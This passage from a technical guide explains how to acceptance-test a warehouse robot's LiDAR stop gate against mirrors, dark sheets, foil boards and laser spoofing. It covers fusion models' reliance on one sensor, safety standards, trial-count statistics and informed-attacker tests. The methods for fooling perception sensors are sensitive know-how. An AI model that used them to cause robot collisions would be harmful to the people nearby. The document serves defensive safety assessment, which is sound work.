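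Khan and colleagues also simulated an attack by adding a pedestrian to a camera image and corresponding points to a LiDAR scan. The detector reported the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. But the detector was PointPillars, which they describe as a LiDAR-only model, so the single published example shows that false points can fool a LiDAR detector. It doesn't show that agreement between two sensors caused the error.

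### Learned fusion and an independent stop channel

A second sensor can still help despite these attacks. A robot can use it as an independent stop channel, which has its own decision rule and can stop the motors without approval from other software. A learned fusion model instead combines data from several sensors in a neural network, which may learn to rely mostly on one of them.

Zhu and colleagues measured this by attacking one sensor at a time and recording the change in each system's final confidence. They converted the changes into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

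| Fusion system | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEVFusion | 81% | 19% | Not used |
| Radarnet | 90% | Not used | 10% |
| HD-FPNet | 19% | 72% | 9% |
| RRPN | Not used | 1% | 99% |
| WBFusion | 37% | 35% | 28% |

WBFusion combines finished detections from separate models, and it depends on its sensors the most evenly of the five methods. The other four combine the data earlier, and each depends heavily on one sensor.

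Tests with missing data support the same conclusion. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) gave each object a 50 per cent chance of losing all its LiDAR points, much as an absorbing surface might remove them. Performance fell by about half for both LiDAR-only and fusion models, even though the fusion models still had camera images of the objects. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) kept only the LiDAR points in the front quarter of the view, which cut the average precision of two fusion models, BEVFusion and TransFusion, by 89 and 95 per cent. Removing the camera images reduced precision much less.

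Relying on the camera is no safer. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked camera-LiDAR fusion models through the camera alone, and MOBA's painted plate also worked against a fused detector.

Newer designs try to correct this dependence. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) weights each sensor by its estimated reliability, and its model recovered objects from the camera when LiDAR data was missing. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) trains one network on both sensors together and on each alone, so it can work with whichever remains. Both address sensor failures and corrupted data. A mirror is a harder case because it can produce a complete, plausible scan, with little to indicate that the LiDAR is unreliable.

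Zhu and colleagues provide the best evidence for a separate channel in a comparison on 100 KITTI scenes. An object on the car's roof, designed to fool cameras and LiDAR, reduced the camera's detection rate to 1 per cent and the LiDAR's to 51 per cent. The radar still detected every car, so the "either" rule did too. The radar signals were simulated, but the result shows how a sensor whose detections count on their own can defeat an attack not designed to fool it. The same rule failed against the foil boards, which fooled all three sensors.

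None of these trials connected a separate stop channel to a robot's brakes. An assessor can check whether a robot has such a channel by feeding it a recorded LiDAR scan of an empty aisle while a foam obstacle stands in front of the second sensor. The robot should move slowly during this test and have an emergency stop that does not depend on either sensor. If the robot keeps driving, the second sensor cannot stop it on its own, at least for that obstacle. If it stops, the assessor should repeat the test with the real LiDAR and with the suspect mirror or foil in front of both sensors.

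## Set the acceptance test

For an acceptance test, the assessor needs a plan, written before the first run, that states what the robot must do, what the tester will put in its way and how many failures are too many. Stopping once for a foam obstacle is not enough to pass. Current standards specify targets that represent a person in dark clothing, but they mostly leave the mirrors, dark sheets and shaped objects to the assessor.

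### What the standards ask for

The current edition of IEC 61496-3, the product standard for safety laser scanners, is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025). It covers near-infrared sensors that detect people by diffuse reflection, the scattering of light from matt surfaces. The scanner must react to a test piece anywhere in its detection zone, whether the piece is moving or still. The supplier states the smallest object the scanner can detect, between 30 and 200 millimetres, and for a single-line scanner the test piece is a cylinder of that diameter.

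*Safety Scanner calibration*, a product page from the test-target maker Acktar, specifies that the black cylinder should have a diffuse reflectance of 1.6 to 2.0 per cent at the sensor's wavelength and be at least 200 millimetres long. These figures come from an older European version of the standard, so the assessor should check them against the 2025 text. Acktar also sells white and retroreflective targets for the other optical extremes.

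IEC based the standard's minimum reflectance on people's clothing, and notes that a scanner may miss anything darker. A scanner may also miss a mirror-like object that scatters less light than the black test piece, so it can meet the standard and still miss a clean mirror. Its self-checks do not help, because they are designed to detect faults in the scanner. For example, one accepted check scans a reference object outside the detection zone, which can reveal an ageing laser but not a mirror in the aisle.

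The standard does not cover outdoor use or complex object classification, so it gives little support to a gate that relies on a detector. IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people, is broader and sorts sensors into performance classes. If a supplier applies both documents, IEC requires class C for a type 2 scanner and class D for the more demanding type 3.

ISO 13849-1 covers the whole control system and grades its safety functions from performance level a to e. Level d, a common rating for safety scanners, corresponds to between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours. That rate is calculated from component failures, so it leaves out the errors that occur when a working scanner correctly times light from a mirror.

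The main standard for the robot itself is ISO 3691-4, in ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023). It applies to driverless trucks, including autonomous mobile robots, and sets requirements for preparing the zones where they operate. It excludes trucks meant for public zones, so a hospital or pavement robot may need a different standard. It includes tests for detecting people, rules on modifying trucks and a clause on commissioning. Acktar links the standard to a black target of 2 to 6 per cent reflectance, and a target at the top of that range could return three times as much light as one at the bottom. ISO has marked the 2023 edition for revision.

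Neither standard mentions deliberate deception in its scope. The ISO standard covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. That plausibly includes a mirror left in an aisle, but it is less clear that it includes one placed there to cause a collision.

The European Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, goes further by requiring control systems, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement applies from January 2027. A deliberately placed mirror could count as such an attempt, although the Regulation prescribes no mirror test. A manufacturer who decides that the threat is not foreseeable should at least write down why, since mirrors are cheap and their effect on LiDAR is public knowledge.

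### A plan for a warehouse robot at 2 m/s

The example robot carries goods through aisles that people also use. It has a single-line safety scanner with a protective field, and a 128-channel LiDAR with a stop zone that counts points. Either can stop the motors. The hazard is that the robot hits a person standing in its path.

With the brakes and reaction times assumed earlier, the robot needs 3.0 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, plus an allowance of 10 centimetres. The gate must therefore detect the person at 3.1 metres or more and command a stop by 2.5 metres. The assessor should first measure the real stopping distance with the heaviest load and worn brakes, and replace these figures if it is longer.

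A black cylinder and a soft dummy in dark work clothes represent the person. The cylinder has the diameter for which the supplier specifies the scanner, and it makes the result comparable with the standard. The dummy has the height and outline that a detector or 3D stop zone would encounter in use. The next table lists the surfaces and objects to add.

| Item | Error to look for | Control | What to vary |
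|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing cloth over the target | Missed obstacle | Ordinary grey cloth | Target facing the sensor, then turned 30 and 60 degrees |
| Upright mirror in front of the target | Missed obstacle | Matt board of the same size | Angle in small steps near 0 degrees, then up to 60 |
| Clear pane across the route | Missed obstacle | Pane with a matt film | Same as for the mirror |
| Retroreflective panel beside the target | Missed obstacle or phantom | Same panel, covered | Distance between panel and target |
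| Shaped or ordinary objects around the target | Missed obstacle | Plain objects, or the same objects at random positions | Position and direction of approach |
| Mirror beside an empty route | False stop or wrong position | Same mirror, covered | Straight pass, turn, and a slow pass at 0.5 m/s |
| Mirror sheet on an empty floor | False stop or wrong position | Matt sheet of the same size | Distance and direction of approach |

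The robot has to stop before it reaches the mirror or the pane, even if nobody is standing behind it. The tester needs an emergency stop that does not depend on either LiDAR, and should start the tests at walking pace.

Bench measurements of each material show which angles are worth testing. The tester can then park the robot 5, 3.1, 2.5 and 1 metres from each arrangement and record the returns. This static test quickly finds arrangements that leave few points in the stop zone, but it cannot replace the moving test, because a mirror's effect may appear only along part of the route.

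The moving test has two stages. In the first, the tester tries many arrangements about three times each, starting far enough away for the robot to reach full speed. A gate that fails in 30 per cent of approaches still has a 34 per cent chance of passing all three runs, so the assessor should rank the arrangements by how late the stop command came as well as by outright failures. An arrangement that triggers the stop at 2.6 metres should get more runs than one that triggers it at 3.1.

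The second stage tests each of the three worst arrangements in 60 new approaches. The first-stage runs do not count towards the 60 because they were used to select these arrangements. Another 60 approaches use the targets without any added surface.

The pass criteria for missed obstacles could then be:

- In all 60 approaches with each arrangement, the gate commands a stop no later than 2.5 metres from the nearest solid surface.
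- The robot comes to rest at least 10 centimetres away.
- The gate also passes all 60 approaches with the uncovered targets.

False stops need their own limit, because a gate that stops for everything would meet the first set of criteria. The operator sets this limit according to how much delay the site can accept and what an abrupt stop does to the load. If a false-stop rate of up to 10 per cent is tolerable for a given mirror, 61 passes with no more than two false stops would support the claim that the gate stays within that rate.

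With 42 arrangements in the first stage, the plan needs 126 approaches in that stage and 240 in the second. At three minutes each, they take about 18 hours, not including the false-stop runs. That is a small burden compared with a collision, but somebody will still want to shorten the test, usually by counting scans instead of approaches.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a gate fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

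p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 trials, p is 4.9 per cent. A gate that misses one person in twenty under attack would have nearly a 5 per cent chance of passing. With more trials, 3/n is a good approximation of p.

The next table gives the number of independent trials needed to rule out a given failure rate at 95 per cent confidence, depending on how many failures occur.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
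|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The test plan must set the number of allowed failures, and so the column of the table, in advance. If the tester plans 60 trials and one fails, the true failure rate could be as high as 7.7 per cent. Adding 33 trials after that failure to reach the 93 in the table gives the gate a second chance to pass, which the table does not account for.

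A 5 per cent limit on the failure rate is a weak guarantee. If a patch stays in an aisle while robots make 200 approaches to people there, a gate that fails 5 per cent of the time will miss about ten obstacles. To claim a limit of 1 per cent, testers need 299 trials without a failure for each arrangement, which may still be feasible for the worst one. Good gates can also fail the 60-trial test. A gate with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of completing it without a failure.

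Nobody demonstrates a performance level by driving a robot around because, by the same arithmetic, showing fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours would take about 3 million hours without one, or about 340 years. Engineers instead calculate that rate from component data and the design of the control system. An assessor should therefore report both the trial result and the performance level, without combining them into one number.

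Pooling trials from different arrangements can also overstate the result. Sixty trials without a failure, spread evenly over twelve arrangements, leave five for each, and five trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. The pooled upper limit of 5 per cent applies to a robot that meets the twelve arrangements at random, but an attacker would choose the worst one.

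### Why scans are not trials

At 2 metres per second and 10 scans per second, the robot records 25 scans over 5 metres, so sixty approaches produce 1,500 scans. If the scans were all independent and none contained a failure, the failure rate would be below 0.2 per cent, which looks far better than 5 per cent.

The scans are not independent, because the mirror and the target stay in place throughout an approach and the sensor moves only 20 centimetres between scans. A standard formula estimates how many independent observations N scans are worth:

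N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of scans per approach and r is the correlation between scans in the same approach. With r = 0.8, the 1,500 scans are equivalent to about 74 independent ones. With r = 1, they are equivalent to 60, one for each approach.

Scan counts are still useful for some purposes, such as comparing two filters on the same recordings, but the error bars should then allow for dependence between scans. Bouferroum and colleagues did this for MirrorGuard with a block bootstrap, which resamples whole stretches of consecutive scans instead of single ones.

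An approach counts as a new trial only if the tester removes the surface and the target, puts them back, and sends the robot from the start again. Mixing the test arrangements and controls in random order helps prevent a draining battery or a change in daylight from affecting only one arrangement. Using more than one robot also helps, because sixty approaches with a single unit cannot show how much units differ, and a unit with a slightly misaligned scanner may be the one that fails.

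### What ATLAS can test

Testers can run many more tests on recorded data than in a warehouse aisle. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest such test for attacks on LiDAR detectors. It alters real driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset to simulate two kinds of laser spoofing, and contains over 460,000 point clouds in twelve versions.

Six versions add a phantom car, made of 100 to 1,000 points copied from a real car elsewhere in the data. The software then removes the returns from behind the phantom that it would block. The other six delete 90 to 100 per cent of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide, centred on a real vehicle. The deletion rates come from earlier measurements with a physical spoofer. Attacked and clean periods alternate every 32 scans, or about 3.2 seconds, which also tests detectors that combine several scans.

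The attack with the densest phantoms at a fixed place in the scene succeeded in 32 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the detector. Deleting points in a 20-degree sector hid the target from all nine detectors in at least 94 per cent of cases. Detectors that did better on clean data tended to resist deletion better but accept more phantoms. This pattern is only suggestive, because several of the nine detectors are variants of one another.

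Zhang and colleagues suspect a common training method in which developers paste the points of cars into other scans, much as the attack does. Their evidence is indirect. Adding a memory module to one detector made deletion slightly less effective but raised the phantoms' success rate in five of six settings. Retraining the same detectors without pasted cars would be a more direct test.

One detector that combines four scans missed the target in about 47 per cent of cases after a single attacked scan and about 90 per cent after four. The miss rate fell to about 15 per cent on the first clean scan. The detector therefore recovered quickly once the returns came back, but combining scans did little to keep the target visible while they were missing. A dark sheet would still be there after 3.2 seconds, so the robot might never get that clean scan.

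A good ATLAS score is weak evidence of how a system handles passive surfaces such as dark sheets and mirrors. The deletion test comes closest to a dark sheet, but it doesn't model the surface's material or angle. Its success rate varies with distance as a laser spoofer's does, which may differ from how a dark surface behaves. It also leaves a gap where returns are deleted, whereas a mirror would fill that gap with returns from somewhere else. The phantom test includes neither a mirror board nor the dimming that a mirror causes, and it places the phantom cars at least 15 metres ahead, far outside a 3.1-metre protective field. The targets are all vehicles, not people. Zhang and colleagues also leave validation of ATLAS against spoofing hardware to future work.

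A bad score is more informative, since a detector that loses a car when 90 per cent of its points vanish will probably lose a person under the same conditions. An assessor could also adapt the released code to the robot's own recordings, delete the returns inside the outline of a real sheet at the rates measured on the bench, and rerun this as a regression test whenever the supplier changes the detector.

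### Test against someone who knows the defence

A fixed list of surfaces mostly tests the gate against an attacker who knows nothing about it. In a stronger test, one tester plays the attacker and gets the design documents, all thresholds, the robot's logs, and a fixed budget of hours and materials. The tester should list the assumptions behind the defence and then try to break each one.

MirrorGuard is a good example because its assumptions are explicit, and each one suggests a test that narrowly violates it. For instance, it assumes that the phantom lies within a limited depth behind the board and stays in view over several scans. Bouferroum and colleagues left moving mirrors, curved mirrors and hidden obstacles out of their informed-attacker test, so a new test should include them.

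The start-up procedure should also be tested, because MirrorGuard sets one of its confirmation thresholds in proportion to the highest suspicion score it finds during calibration. For the real recordings, Bouferroum and colleagues chose opening scans without a phantom object. If the calibration scans contained a mirror phantom, the threshold would be higher under the formula, and the filter might then accept similar phantoms for the rest of its operation. Starting the robot in front of a mirror would show whether this happens.

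The gate fails the informed attacker's test if the attacker finds one arrangement that reliably defeats it, so there is no need to estimate a failure rate. If the attacker finds nothing, 60 clean trials put an upper limit on the failure rate for the arrangements tested, but not for others that a more skilled attacker might find. The report should therefore state how long the attacker searched and what they tried.

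### Check the simulator first

The attacker will probably search in a simulator, where trying thousands of arrangements takes little effort. The simulator has to reproduce the relevant physics. CARLA's standard ray casting treats every surface as matt, so a mirror produces no phantom and any gate would pass the test. Bouferroum and colleagues added a second virtual sensor at the real sensor's mirrored position to create the phantoms.

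The added sensor's position agreed with the mirror formula to within 0.03 millimetres, which shows that the program does what its designers intended. The earlier comparison with a real mirror is better evidence, because an error in the physics would have shown up there.

Position is only part of the check. The assessor should record a scene without the surface, simulate the surface in it, and then record the scene again with the real one. The two versions should agree on four things:

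- the positions of the returns
- the number of returns in the stop zone
- their intensity, if any part of the gate uses it
- the gate's decision

The recordings used for this check must differ from those used to tune the simulator. The assessor should compare the results approach by approach, because a simulator and a robot can each fail in 5 of 60 approaches without failing in the same ones. The dangerous mismatch is when the simulated robot stops but the real one drives on. If this happens even once, the assessor should find the cause before using the simulator to rule out any arrangement. The check holds only for the range it covered, so a simulator that matches recordings of a mirror at 10 metres may be wrong at 2 metres.

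### Changes that require a new test

A pass applies only to the configuration and kind of site tested. For example, the same calibration procedure set MirrorGuard's two thresholds to 14.1 and 0.109 in simulation, but to 5.4 and 0.049 on the real Ouster sensor. Using the simulation thresholds on the real sensor, or the reverse, would have changed the filter's behaviour considerably.

| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to repeat |
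|---|---|---|
| Sensor model, wavelength or mounting height | Materials, beam spacing and angles all change | Bench measurements and the full plan |
| Sensor firmware or return mode | The sensor may choose or discard returns differently | Bench measurements and the worst arrangements |
| Detector, training data or filter | The model may have new weaknesses | Replay of old recordings, search by the informed attacker, worst arrangements |
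| Stop zone, point threshold or confirmation time | The gate reacts earlier or later | Worst arrangements and false stops |
| Speed, load or brakes | The last safe point moves | Stopping distance, then the worst arrangements |
| New glazing, polished metal, floor coating or workwear | The site adds surfaces that nobody tested | Arrangements that include the new surfaces |

Replaying old recordings is a quick first check after a change to the detector, but it cannot test new sensor firmware, because the recordings were made with the old firmware. The robot should also log its software versions and settings, so that the operator notices when an automatic update has invalidated the test.

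Anyone who makes a substantial modification, including a digital one, can count as the manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. An operator who plans to replace the detector or disable a filter should first ask whether the change would qualify.

### Signs of a misleading pass

Some passes come from a weakness in the test. The following signs should send the assessor back to the logs:

- The robot also stopped for the covered mirror or the plain board when the route should have been clear, so it may have reacted only to the stand.
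- The sheet or mirror was dirty, creased or badly aligned, and no one measured its effect on the returns that day.
- The robot was already slowing for a bend or for another object before it reached the patch.
- The stop came from a lost data connection, a localisation fault or the safety driver.
- The report gives thousands of scans but not the number of approaches.
- The target was white, upright and larger than the smallest object that the gate must detect.
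- The supplier tested the detector but not the component that stops the motors.
- The tester removed failed runs as "invalid" under a rule written after the runs.
- The gate failed several batches before it passed one. With a true failure rate of 5 per cent, ten batches of 60 trials have a 38 per cent chance of producing at least one clean batch.
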